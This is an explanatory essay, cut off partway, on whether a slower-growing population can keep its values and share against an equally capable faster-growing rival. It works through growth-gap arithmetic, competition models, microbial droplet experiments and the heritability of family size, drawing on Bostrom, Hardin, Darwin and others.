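# Can a slow-growing population keep its values against a faster-growing rival of equal capability?

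## The two populations and the argument that the slower one must suppress or be displaced

When groups living side by side grow at different rates, the slower group becomes a smaller share of the total population, even if it never loses a member. Demographers study this in religious sects and ethnic minorities, and ecologists study it in species that compete for the same food. Philosophers who write about the long-term future also worry that if one group limits its numbers so that its members can live well, and a rival group does not, the rival may come to dominate.

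Two imaginary populations, Slow and Fast, begin with 10 million members each and have the same skills, technology and output per person. Slow's population stays constant. Fast's grows at 1% a year, which is an ordinary rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put world population growth at just over 1% in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The growth gap, Fast's yearly growth rate minus Slow's, is therefore one percentage point. Each group has its own values and wants them to last.

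### Why a population might limit its growth

Income is the oldest reason. The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus argued in 1798 that the poor could never permanently escape poverty, because better conditions would let more of their children survive and the larger population would use up the gain. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. When Bostrom wrote, the world economy had grown by about 3% a year for three decades, but income per person had grown by only roughly 2% a year because the population had grown too. A population of constant size could turn all of its economic growth into higher incomes, although with fewer new workers its economy might also grow more slowly.

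Parents with two children can also give each child more attention and schooling than parents with eight, and they keep more leisure. Bostrom (2004) observes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine the opposite extreme, in which people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would probably restrict how often people did this, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs, because otherwise the welfare system would soon go bankrupt.

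John Stuart Mill devoted a chapter of *Principles of Political Economy* to the stationary state, in which wealth and population stop growing. He feared that people would root out every wild shrub and flower to feed a larger population that was no happier than a small one, and he hoped they would choose the stationary state long before necessity forced them into it.

These reasons all concern how well people live and don't require Slow to be numerous, which will matter in deciding what Slow loses when Fast outgrows it.

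Malthus and his followers studied how growth affects the growing population itself. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. These predictions failed because economies grew faster, and populations more slowly, than expected. Work on how growth affects a neighbour that does not grow is more recent. Andrew Bard Schmookler wrote about this effect in human societies in 1984, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about it in a race to colonise space in 1998. Bostrom's 2004 paper applied it to the evolution of future minds. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition, especially against what he calls locusts, agents that want only to expand and consume as fast as possible.

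### The argument in four premises

Applied to Slow and Fast, the argument runs as follows.

1. The growth gap persists.
2. Children keep the values of their parents' group.
3. Power follows numbers.
4. The stronger group takes over the weaker one or reshapes it.

Therefore Slow must stop Fast's growth while it still can, or lose its place to Fast. Slow matches Fast only at the start and becomes relatively weaker every year it waits, so a population that accepts the argument has a reason to act early, before Fast has done it any harm.

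The spread of farming shows how the premises fit together. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes how farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support more people. When growing populations brought the two into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win, and over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than the people they replaced. Assadi regards this account only as a plausible reading of the evidence. The example also differs from the case of Slow and Fast, who have the same technology, because farming was a better technology for feeding people from land.

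Each premise can fail, and each failure might let Slow hold its position despite the growth gap. Any condition that lets Slow do this is a protective asymmetry.

The growth gap may close by itself. Fast may run short of land or food, or its members may come to want smaller families, as people in high-income countries did. Bostrom thinks the extent of that change would have surprised Malthus. The gap may also close if Slow's members give up their restraint.

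Values may spread from one group to the other. Bostrom argues that for a population to preserve its values forever, its members must either live forever without changing their minds or reproduce almost exclusively in ways that pass on their preferences undiluted. Otherwise the group has to win over at least as many outsiders as it loses. Conversion helps Slow if enough of Fast's children prefer Slow's way of life, since Fast then raises Slow's recruits. But a few defections from Fast would not be enough. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women had nine children on average, kept growing despite high rates of defection.

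A larger population may not have more power. The argument that it does is clearest where the two groups share a state. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would entitle a fast-multiplying supermajority to political control, including control over taxes, transfers and property rules. They are writing about software minds that copy themselves, but a majority of human voters has the same entitlement. Where the groups live in separate states, Fast's extra members have no vote in Slow's affairs. They may not even make Fast richer, because average income falls when a population outgrows its economy.

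Schmookler gives the darkest account of conquest in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He imagines a group of tribes within reach of one another, all peaceful except one. That tribe destroys one neighbour, subjugates another and drives a third into remote country. The remaining tribes can defend themselves successfully only by becoming more like the aggressor. Schmookler concludes that the ways of power spread through the whole system in all four outcomes. Flight helps only beyond the reach of other societies, and he argues that because power keeps growing, a society can only postpone the confrontation.

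Slow could do what the tribes that imitate their enemy do, and abandon its limits on growth to keep up. Its people would survive but its way of life would not, so imitation is still a form of displacement. Bostrom adds that this can happen before anyone attacks, because a group that expects to lose may give up the practices that put it at a disadvantage.

Schmookler grants, however, that wars among Europe's industrial powers and Soviet rule over satellite states changed the defeated societies only to a limited degree. He expects deep change mainly where the victor won because of a major cultural difference that affects power. But if Fast ever defeats Slow, their different attitudes to family size will have decided the outcome, so Fast would be likely to change Slow's restraint.

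The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance, which is still far too high to ignore.

The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because "suppress or lose" leaves out other options. Slow could protect itself without stopping Fast from growing, or could limit Fast's growth with Fast's consent. Assadi names three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. He multiplies the chance that there is no world government by the chance that coordination then also fails, and by the chance that defenders then also lack a strong advantage. The product is a minimum for the probability that competition takes the world in a direction almost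 no one would have chosen, but only if competition must win whenever all three conditions are absent. That is doubtful for Slow and Fast, because even without those conditions Fast's growth might stop or its children might leave. Bostrom is more pessimistic. He thinks that a single power that restrains itself among unrestrained rivals will eventually fall behind, and that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could prevent this.

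Suppression has its own drawbacks. Carlsmith writes that constraining a competitor might involve, among other things, enforced limits on its reproduction, technical progress and military strength. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He still believes that the best futures would need a good deal of such constraint, at least against locusts, which want only to expand and so can't be offered a bargain. Fast grows faster than Slow, but nothing in the example makes its members unwilling to bargain.

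### Equal per head or equal in total

"Equal capability" can mean that a member of Slow is as skilled, well equipped and productive as a member of Fast, or that the two populations have the same total output and strength. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both are true at the start, when each population has 10 million members.

After about 70 years of growth at 1%, Fast has 20 million members and Slow still has 10 million. If equal capability means equal per head, Fast now has twice as many workers, soldiers and inventors as Slow. If it means equal in total, each member of Slow must do as much as two members of Fast, and the balance has not changed. The argument therefore works only if capability per head stays equal. If Slow raised its capability per head 1% a year faster than Fast did, it would never fall behind in total capability.

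Much of the writing on this subject gives the rival an advantage besides faster growth. In Bostrom's 2004 scenarios, the winning agents are more efficient than the ones they replace because they strip out everything that does not add to output. Fast has no such advantage over Slow, so some of Bostrom's reasons for pessimism do not apply, and an argument about the two populations has to rest entirely on the difference in growth rates.

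Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an AI with different goals controls 1%. Following Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together should keep 99%. This argument assumes that each side can answer any strategy of the other with an equivalent one. Under that assumption, Slow and Fast should end up with half each, since they start with equal resources. Slow falls behind, despite being equally capable, because it has chosen to rule out one of Fast's strategies, which is having more children.

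### Whether a smaller share is a loss

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can lose out. He describes "eudaemonic" agents, which are conscious and still spend time on love, art, games and conversation, competing with agents that have given such things up for efficiency. The efficient agents might gradually take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until the eudaemonic agents die out. This is absolute displacement, in which a population loses its members, its holdings or its values altogether. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up a steadily falling fraction of the population and own a falling fraction of its wealth. This is relative displacement. When Fast reaches 90 million members, Slow may still have all of its 10 million people and all of its land, but it will be a tenth of the combined population.

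Bostrom counts even relative displacement as a disaster. He doubts that a dwindling minority could protect its property in the long run, so the milder outcome may turn into the worse one. Even if the property were safe, he sees "a tremendous loss of opportunity", because the efficient agents would consume space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would have put to more meaningful use. Strict property rights would not prevent this, because they would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already own, and the efficient agents would reach most of the unclaimed resources first.

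That verdict depends on who the rivals are. In one of Bostrom's scenarios they have no consciousness, and in the other their lives are endless drudgery, so whatever they consume is more or less wasted. Fast's members, however, are people whose lives have value. Slow also may not lose an opportunity when Fast fills an empty valley, since Slow did not want more members to put there. If Slow wanted to keep the valley wild, as Mill would have, it does lose something. Bostrom accepts that rivals who reduce a group's share of resources can still benefit it on balance if they increase the total.

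Shulman and Bostrom take the opposing view much further. They compare giving all resources to humans with giving humans 0.01% and leaving the rest to digital minds that are very good at turning resources into well-being. They suggest that, by ordinary human standards, the 0.01% share might be "90+%" as desirable as having everything, because total resources would be many orders of magnitude larger than today's. On this view, Slow's members have no complaint about a shrinking share as long as it is secure. They keep their houses and schools, and may get better ones by trading with a larger neighbour.

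Shulman and Bostrom offer the 90% figure as a judgement and do not derive it. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint and suggests that the figure presumably rests on extra resources adding little once everyone has a high standard of living. The post also notes that Bostrom had earlier doubted this. Even if this is right, it does not cover relative goods, such as status and influence over decisions that both populations share. A member of Slow who cares about these loses something as Fast grows, however rich Slow becomes.

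The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they judge different futures. In 2004 Bostrom was considering a world handed over to agents whose lives were empty or nearly so, while in 2020 he and Shulman were considering one shared with minds that flourish. If Fast's members live well and Slow wants only to go on living as it does, relative displacement does Slow little harm. The harm is large if Slow wants its values to shape most of the future, even when nobody takes anything from it. Either way, Slow's tiny share is worth having only while it is safe, and Shulman and Bostrom say the harder problem is finding an arrangement that stably keeps one party from trampling the other.

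It makes sense to test the premises in order, first how fast Slow loses ground and what happens when resources run out, then whether restraint and values survive across generations, and finally whether a larger population gains wealth and political control. Slow's possible responses come next: defending what it holds, claiming new territory first, stopping Fast by force, and agreeing on limits that both sides can enforce.

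## Calculating how fast the slower population loses ground, and what happens when resources run out

A short calculation shows how long a given growth gap takes to make Slow a small minority. It assumes at first that neither population runs short of land, food or other resources, which can't remain true forever.

### The share equation

Let S₀ and F₀ be the sizes of Slow and Fast at the start, and let s and f be their yearly growth rates. If the rates stay constant, then after t years

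S = S₀e^(st) and F = F₀e^(ft),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Dividing one by the other gives

S/F = (S₀/F₀)e^(−gt),

where g = f − s is the growth gap. The ratio of Slow to Fast shrinks by the factor e^(−gt). If the two start level, Slow's share of the combined population is 1/(1 + e^(gt)).

Slow falls to a tenth of the total population when Fast is nine times as large. That happens when e^(gt) = 9, or t = ln 9/g. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, with a growth gap of 1% a year this takes about 220 years, or seven to eight generations. The change is hard to notice at first. Slow's share drops by a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, and after 25 years it is still 44%.

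The table gives the time Slow takes to fall from half of the combined population to a smaller share.

| Growth gap | Falls to 25% | Falls to 10% | Falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1,100 years | 2,200 years | 4,600 years |
| 0.5% a year | 220 years | 440 years | 920 years |
| 1% a year | 110 years | 220 years | 460 years |
| 2% a year | 55 years | 110 years | 230 years |
| Fast doubles every ten days | 16 days | 32 days | 66 days |

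The last row is for minds that can copy themselves. Bostrom suggests that uploads, human minds scanned from brains and run on computers, could multiply almost instantly because a copy needs no childhood. He puts their potential doubling time at "days or less". If Fast consisted of such minds and doubled every ten days, Slow's share would fall below 2% in the time a government took to pass a law, if that took two months.

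Only the difference between the two growth rates enters the equation. If Slow grew at 2% a year and Fast at 3%, Slow would still fall to a tenth of the combined population in about 220 years, but it would by then have about 800 million members instead of 10 million. The equation therefore measures Slow's share of the population, and a falling share doesn't by itself mean that Slow loses members.

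Starting with ten times as many members as Fast would delay each stage of Slow's decline by only ln 10/g, or 230 years at a 1% gap. Cutting the gap from 1% to 0.1% would multiply all the times in the table by ten. A gap that eventually closes does limited damage, because the ratio of the two populations depends on the sum of the yearly gaps. If they started from equal numbers and Fast outgrew Slow by 1% a year for fifty years and then stopped, Slow's share of the total would stay at about 38%.

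### Why exponential growth has to stop

Growing at 1% a year, Fast would have more than four quadrillion members after 2,000 years, or about thirty per square metre of the Earth's land.

Moving into space would only postpone the limit. Bostrom notes that even if people colonised the universe in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially, as a fixed power of time. After t years, the region within their reach would be a sphere with a radius of t light years. Its volume grows as t³, so the volume added each year grows as t², the rate that Bostrom gives. The sphere grows by a fraction of about 3/t a year, which is 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000. If resources were spread evenly through space, resources per head would start to fall after year 300 for a population growing at 1% a year, and after about 43 days for one that doubled every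 ten days.

Bostrom expects a freely copying population to grow until average income is too low for its members to reproduce often, the condition Malthus described. Fast's growth must end eventually, through scarcity or by choice. What happens to Slow when Fast reaches a limit depends on how crowding stops growth, and different models of crowding produce opposite results.

### Competition for a fixed capacity

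Ecologists usually begin with the logistic equation, in which a population's growth slows steadily as it fills its environment. Mallet (2012), in *The struggle for existence*, sets out its extension to two competitors, known as the Lotka-Volterra equations. For Slow and Fast they are

(1/S) dS/dt = r_S[1 − (S + aF)/K_S]

(1/F) dF/dt = r_F[1 − (F + bS)/K_F].

The left side of each equation is growth per head. r_S and r_F are the populations' growth rates when they have plenty of room, and K_S and K_F are the sizes at which each would level off if it lived alone. The coefficient a is the effect of one more member of Fast on Slow's growth, divided by the effect of one more member of Slow, and b is the same ratio with the populations swapped. Two populations that need exactly the same things have a = b = 1 and the same capacity, K.

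Suppose that each starts with 1 unit, that K is 1,000, and that the growth rates with plenty of room are 1% for Slow and 2% for Fast. The bracket is the same in both equations, so Fast's percentage growth rate is always twice Slow's, however crowded the environment becomes. Fast doubles twice every time Slow doubles, so F = S². Growth stops when S + S² = 1,000, and Slow stays at about 31 units and Fast at about 969. Slow ends up with only 3% of the total, although its number of units never falls.

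Nothing restores this balance after a shock. If a famine kills half of each population, both regrow into the empty space, but Fast regrows faster, and Slow ends up with about 22 units instead of 31. A second famine of the same size leaves it with about 16. Mallet notes that growth rates don't affect where two competitors settle in a constant environment, but do affect the result when the environment fluctuates.

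Slow does much better if it lives on different resources from its rival, so this difference would be a protective asymmetry. With a = b = 0.5, each population crowds itself twice as much as it crowds the other, and both settle at about 667 units whatever their growth rates. A fishing people and a farming people might be in roughly this position.

These results depend on how the textbook equations multiply crowding by r, which means that crowding has no effect on a population with zero growth. In the running example, Slow grows at 0%, so r_S is zero and so is the whole right side of Slow's equation. Slow would keep its 10 million members no matter how many people crowded in around it. Mallet lists this among several known paradoxes of the logistic equation that arise from this multiplication.

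The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst wrote the equation differently in 1838, with growth per head equal to r − αN. Here N is the number of individuals and α is the amount by which each one lowers everybody's growth. If Slow and Fast feel crowding equally, their growth rates are

r_S − α(S + F) and r_F − α(S + F).

Subtracting one growth rate from the other cancels the crowding terms and leaves the original growth gap, so the share equation still holds after the environment fills up. By then Fast has stopped growing, so the gap can persist only if Slow shrinks. In the running example, Slow would lose 1% of its members each year and halve about every 69 years. Its displacement would then be absolute as well as relative, even though neither population had attacked the other.

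Having different needs still helps Slow in Verhulst's version, but less. Slow survives beside a fully grown Fast only if a is smaller than r_S/r_F. With growth rates of 1% and 2%, their needs must overlap by less than half. A population with zero growth can survive only if Fast puts no pressure on it.

Mallet became interested in the problem while studying two butterfly species in Ecuador, *Heliconius himera* and *Heliconius erato*. They are almost the same size and feed on the same plants. One lives in dry upland forest and the other in wet rainforest, and they replace each other across a zone only 5 km wide. Mallet had supposed that each species had the higher growth rate in its own habitat. According to the textbook equations, that difference should not have mattered, and two species this similar should have been close to a neutral balance. The narrow border fits Verhulst's version better,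 but a single border is weak evidence for a general rule.

### What happens to places that fall vacant

Verhulst's version doesn't say whether crowding prevents births or causes deaths. Argasinski and Broom (2013), in *The nest site lottery*, analyse a model in which it affects only the young. The environment has K nest sites, and every newborn must find an empty one or die. Adults keep their sites for life. If N of the sites are full, a newborn survives with probability 1 − N/K, so Slow's growth per head is

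b_S(1 − N/K) − d_S,

where b_S is its birth rate and d_S its death rate. Fast has the same equation with its own rates.

Suppose both populations have a death rate of 2% a year, and birth rates of 3% for Slow and 4% for Fast. As before, they grow at 1% and 2% in an empty environment, with 1,000 places and 1 unit of each population at the start. Alone, Fast levels off at (1 − d/b)K, which is 500, because half its newborns then find a place, just enough to replace the dead. At that level, half of Slow's newborns also find a place, so Slow adds only 1.5% a year and loses 2%. Slow peaks at about 13 units after about 350 years, then declines at a rate that approaches 0.5% a year, and falls below one unit before year 1,000.

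Slow disappears because its members die at the ordinary rate and Fast has more newborns in the draw for each empty site, even though no member of Slow ever loses a nest to a rival. In the textbook model, Slow kept its 31 units forever because its places never fell vacant. Argasinski and Broom explain that this model is suspect because both births and deaths fall to zero as the environment fills, so adults in a full environment would have to be immortal.

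The population with the most newborns per adult death, b/d, wins the lottery, even if it grows more slowly in an empty environment. Long life could therefore protect a population that breeds slowly. Fast has 4/2, or 2, newborns per death. Suppose that Slow cuts its birth rate to 2% and its death rate to 0.8%, so that its members live 125 years on average against Fast's 50. Slow now grows at only 1.2% a year in an empty environment, but it has 2.5 newborns per death, so Fast dwindles when the environment is full.

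It wouldn't protect a population that has only enough children to replace its dead. In an open lottery where half of all newborns fail to find a place, Slow needs two newborns for every death to stay the same size. It would have to breed as intensively as its rival, and half of its children would die. Slow adopted its limits on growth to avoid that kind of life.

The alternative is to take Slow's places out of the lottery. If every place left by a member of Slow goes to another member, one child per death is enough to maintain Slow's numbers, whatever Fast's birth rate. Such a rule is useful even if it works imperfectly. For example, if Slow has a death rate of 2%, keeps nine-tenths of its vacated places and loses the rest, it shrinks by 0.2% a year and takes about 350 years to halve. Among people, inheritance of property and control of borders can both reserve places in this way, as long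 as the larger population respects them.

### Fast, wasteful microbes against slow, efficient ones

Microbiologists can run contests of this kind in a few weeks. Many microbes can use sugar either by fermentation, which is quick but wasteful, or by respiration. Fermentation yields only 2 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per molecule of glucose, according to *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*, whereas respiration can in theory yield up to 38. A cell that ferments in a shared flask leaves less sugar for everyone, but it multiplies before its neighbours can use the sugar they have saved.

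In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, MacLean and Gudelj (2006) grew two yeast strains in competition that had the same genetic background but used glucose differently. The "cheater" strain used the shared sugar for its own reproduction at the group's expense, while the "cooperator" strain used it efficiently. *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* describes how biologists can make a yeast that respires by disabling some of the genes for the proteins that carry sugar into the cell.

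One yeast strain sometimes drove out the other and sometimes coexisted with it, depending on how the environment varied in space and time. The review *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* reports that the wasteful and efficient strains could persist together where conditions were seasonal. A mathematical model matched the experimental data. It reduced the yeast cell to three chemical reactions and assumed that one intermediate product poisons the cell when it builds up. Under that assumption, speed harms the fast cell itself, which it doesn't do in the lottery model.

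Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006) studied restraint in the virus T4, which kills the bacteria it feeds on. They grew it on *Escherichia coli* in the small wells of laboratory plates and moved samples between wells. When they moved samples only between neighbouring wells, more restrained strains succeeded, because a greedy strain soon killed the bacteria around it and ran out of others to infect. When samples could go to any well, greedy strains kept reaching fresh bacteria and came to dominate.

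The droplet experiments separate competitors more completely. In *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013) grew *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium that ferments sugar into lactic acid, in tiny drops of nutrient broth suspended in oil. Each droplet began with a single cell, so only that cell and its descendants could use the sugar inside. After each round of growth, the researchers pooled the cells and started new droplets with them. A cell that produced more descendants from its sugar therefore had more of them founding droplets in the next round, however long it took to produce them.

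Slower-growing mutants with a higher yield took over. Their mutations changed how they took in glucose and shifted them to a more efficient kind of fermentation. The strains that grew faster produced less cell material from the same amount of sugar. In a later review, *Public goods and metabolic strategies*, Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues (2016) explain that in a shared flask this trade-off favours the fast strain, which uses up the sugar before the slow one can reach high numbers.

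McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023) got the same result when they made two such strains compete directly, in *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*. They used a fast strain of *Lactococcus* that gets 2 ATP from each glucose molecule and a slower one that gets 3. They diluted the cells so that about 20% of the droplets held one cell and about 2% held two, and the slower strain gained ground. They also put bacteria from human stool into droplets, and *Phascolarctobacterium faecium*, a gut species that is hard to isolate by ordinary methods, rose from 0.8% of the original community to about 18%.

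Separation can reverse the result of a contest, but it doesn't always favour the slower population. Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021), in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, used the same droplet method on *E. coli*, which releases acetate as waste when it grows quickly on glucose. They expected 53 rounds in droplets to produce bacteria that wasted less. The strain they examined most closely still released as much acetate per unit of glucose as its ancestor, and it grew 39% faster. Its cells were also smaller, so it could make more of them. Another 25 rounds produced no strain that had stopped releasing acetate.

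Rabbers and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the bacteria can reuse their waste. *Lactococcus* can't use the waste product it releases, but *E. coli* can consume its acetate once the glucose is gone. *E. coli* therefore lost little by growing fast in a private droplet. Separation removes the advantage of taking shared resources first, but it makes slow growth an advantage only where fast growth wastes something.

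Fast consumers do not always waste resources. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found a strong negative correlation (−0.74) between how fast yeast consumed glucose and how much cell material it made when glucose was limited, but did not detect this trade-off once it included a medium rich in glucose. A related study, *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations*, suggests that the fast and the efficient types seldom compete because they mostly live in different habitats.

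In some conditions, the fast type can even help the whole population. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that yeast populations did best when some members cheated. Laurence Hurst, one of the researchers, gave part of the reason in The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*. Yeast uses sugar inefficiently when sugar is abundant, so when cheats consume some of the surplus, the cooperators use the rest more efficiently.

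### How far the results apply to people

Efficient *Lactococcus* was protected when the sugar a cell saved stayed with its own descendants. The same reasoning applies to human populations. If Slow and Fast each have their own fishing grounds and can keep the other out, Slow's restraint leaves more fish for Slow's children, whereas in a fishery open to anyone it leaves more for Fast's. This agrees with the lottery model, in which Slow survived if its vacated places went to its own members.

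The slow *Lactococcus* won because it ended each round with more cells than the fast strain would have made from the same sugar. Slow's members, however, use what they save to live better instead of having more children, and a strain that did this in the droplet experiment would lose. If it left half as many cells per droplet as its rival, the ratio of its numbers to the rival's would halve every round, falling to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten rounds.

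A strain with few offspring would lose ground when the researchers pooled the cells and filled new droplets. If they had kept the droplets apart, each line would have kept its own sugar however few descendants it had. Slow therefore needs stricter separation than *Lactococcus* did. Its boundaries have to hold continuously, because any general redistribution of land in proportion to population would shrink its share in the same way. So would an open frontier that both sides settle as fast as they can.

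Slow's high standard of living would be a particular handicap wherever the two populations shared a steady but limited supply of resources. Microbiologists create this condition in a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh nutrients flow continuously while the overflow carries cells away. Bachmann and colleagues' 2016 review explains that the strain that can maintain its numbers on the lowest concentration of nutrient wins. If human populations competed in the same way, the one whose members went on having children at the lowest income would replace the others. As incomes fell, parents in Slow would stop having children sooner than parents who were content with less. Malthusian pressure is most dangerous to Slow in this case, but Slow can stay out of this competition if its property is secure.

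Human carrying capacity is also much harder to determine than the amount of sugar in a droplet. In the 1920s the American biologist Raymond Pearl believed he had discovered a physical law of population growth. He fitted the logistic curve to the population of the United States and predicted, as Mallet recounts, that it would level off at 197 million. The population has since passed 330 million. People can raise carrying capacity through trade and invention, so a prediction that Fast will fill its territory in a particular year deserves little trust. If capacity keeps rising as quickly as Fast's population, crowding may not begin for a long time. Until then, Slow's share of the total population falls, but its numbers need not.

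The models also treat birth rates as fixed traits. Unlike yeast, Fast's members can respond to high rents or scarce land by choosing to have smaller families. If they did so before crowding reached Slow, growth would end with both populations intact. That would resemble the outcome of the textbook equations, but it would result from people's decisions.

Walls between populations don't stop competition within them. In *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities*, van Tatenhove-Pel, de Groot and colleagues (2021) studied lactococci that depended on substances they exchanged, in droplets with different numbers of founding cells. The results depended on which types shared a droplet and on how well the cheats could grow without cooperators. In Bachmann's experiments, a droplet generally held no more than 100 cells, all descended from one founder,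 so a fast mutant was very unlikely to appear inside it and take over. Slow has 10 million members, and some of them will want larger families than the rest. Even with perfect borders, those families would share land and institutions with the rest of Slow, as competing strains share the sugar in a flask.

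## Checking whether restraint survives inside the slow population

If children from Slow's larger families also want large families, those families will grow faster than the rest of Slow, just as Fast grows faster than Slow as a whole.

Suppose that one member of Slow in a million belongs to such a family, and that these families grow by 1% a year while everyone else only replaces themselves. Slow has 10 million members, so the group begins with ten people. It catches up with the rest of Slow when

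e^(0.01t) = 1,000,000, or t = ln 1,000,000/0.01,

which is about 1,400 years. For most of that time hardly anyone would notice. The ten people become 27 after a century, and they don't make up 1% of Slow until about year 920. When they reach half, Slow has 20 million members.

Fast needs only 220 years to reduce Slow to a tenth of the combined population, so at first Slow is in much nearer danger from Fast's growth than from the spread of large families within Slow. The internal danger matters if Slow finds a way to hold its position for many centuries. It also comes sooner if large families are more common at the start. They would make up half of Slow after about 460 years if they started as one member in a hundred, and after 220 years if they started as one in ten.

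### Darwin and Hardin on voluntary restraint

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, doubted in *The Next Million Years* (1952) that people would ever limit their numbers for long. Time's review, *Million-Year Prophecy*, compared the humans in his forecast to fruit flies multiplying in a geneticist's bottle until they starve. Darwin restated part of his case in *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (1953), replying to a critic who expected voluntary family planning to limit population growth.

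Darwin argued that natural selection gave animals a strong sexual instinct, which produced children whether or not the parents wanted them. Contraception breaks that connection, and many people are then content with one or two children. Others want children for their own sake and will have more. If their children inherit the wish, it becomes more common in each generation. Darwin expected it to take the form "It is time for me to have another child", which no particular family size would satisfy. He feared that an instinct for children as strong as the sexual one would destroy all prospect of general prosperity, although he thought a much weaker one would be enough to keep the species going. He expected the change to take thousands of years.

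Darwin also described a faster route, which needs no genetic change and so could work within a few generations. He imagined a cheap contraceptive pill, which did not yet exist, available to everyone on Earth. Any religion that called the pill immoral would grow, because its followers would have the largest families and most children adopt their parents' creed.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin took up Darwin's argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), under the heading "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating". He pointed out that some people respond to an appeal to have fewer children and others ignore it, and that those who ignore it supply more of the next generation. The appeal therefore reduces the proportion of people who respond to it.

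Hardin's essay is better known for its argument about incentives. A herdsman who adds a cow to a common pasture gets all the proceeds from the cow but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman adds cows until the pasture fails. Hardin thought a welfare state put parents in a similar position, because everyone shares the cost of another child. Restraint could then collapse within one generation, long before selection had changed what people wanted.

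The selection that Darwin and Hardin describe requires that children of large families survive about as well as other children and tend to have large families themselves. Both men defended the assumption about survival. Birds that lay too many eggs raise fewer chicks, but Hardin observed that a welfare state keeps the children of improvident parents alive, and Darwin expected general prosperity to do the same. They offered much less evidence that children of large families go on to have large families.

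Hardin wrote in 1968 that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time. Fertility has since fallen below replacement, about 2.1 children per woman, in much of the rich world, where parents kept the freedom to breed that he called intolerable. This is evidence against a rapid failure of voluntary restraint, but it is a weak test of Darwin's instinct, which has had only a few decades to spread.

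### How closely children follow their parents

Since the nineteenth century, researchers have measured how closely people's family sizes resemble their parents', and the resemblance is usually weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of British upper-class families. Among 1,000 mother-daughter pairs from titled families, all with marriages of at least 15 years, the correlation between their numbers of children was 0.21, where 1 would mean a perfect match. In a larger and more mixed sample, it was only 0.04.

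This kind of correlation can come from upbringing as well as genes. Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, and researchers often estimate it by comparing identical with non-identical twins. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews heritability estimates for family size, most of them between 0.2 and 0.4 in modern populations. Where researchers also measured the effect of sharing a childhood home, it was generally smaller than the genetic effect.

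Among Danish twins, the heritability of family size rose from almost nothing before the country's fall in birth rates to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the fall, for women born from 1870 onwards. Collins and Page explain that over a long period selection tends to use up genetic differences that affect the number of offspring. A new environment can then cause other existing differences to affect it. For example, a gene that makes someone more conscientious may have had little influence on family size before contraception and a large one afterwards.

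The resemblance can also weaken. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the size of the family a woman grew up in was twice as strongly linked to her own family size for women born in the late 1920s as for those born in the 1960s. But Vogl (2016) found that in 40 developing countries, mothers and daughters became more alike in family size late in the fertility decline.

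Even a modest resemblance can have a visible effect. In a Danish sample that Collins and Page cite, people with at least four siblings made up 8.8% of those born in 1968 and 1969 but had 15.1% of the cohort's children by the end of 1994, 1.7 times their share. The cohort was still in its mid-twenties, so some of the difference may have come from having children earlier rather than having more in the end.

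### What heritable fertility would do to Slow

Collins and Page put a heritability of 0.3 into the United Nations' method of projecting population. The UN assumed that once a country has completed its transition to small families, its fertility fluctuates around a fixed long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with a standard equation for traits under selection,

Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f).

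Here f is the average number of children per woman, and Δf is its change over five years. h² is heritability, and g is the number of five-year periods in a generation, set at six. θ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in. It is larger than f because large families contain more children. If one couple has one child and another has three, the couples average two children, but the four children grow up in families that average 2.5.

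This raised projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and projected world population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. It also raised Europe's projected population in 2100 from 660 million to about 800 million.

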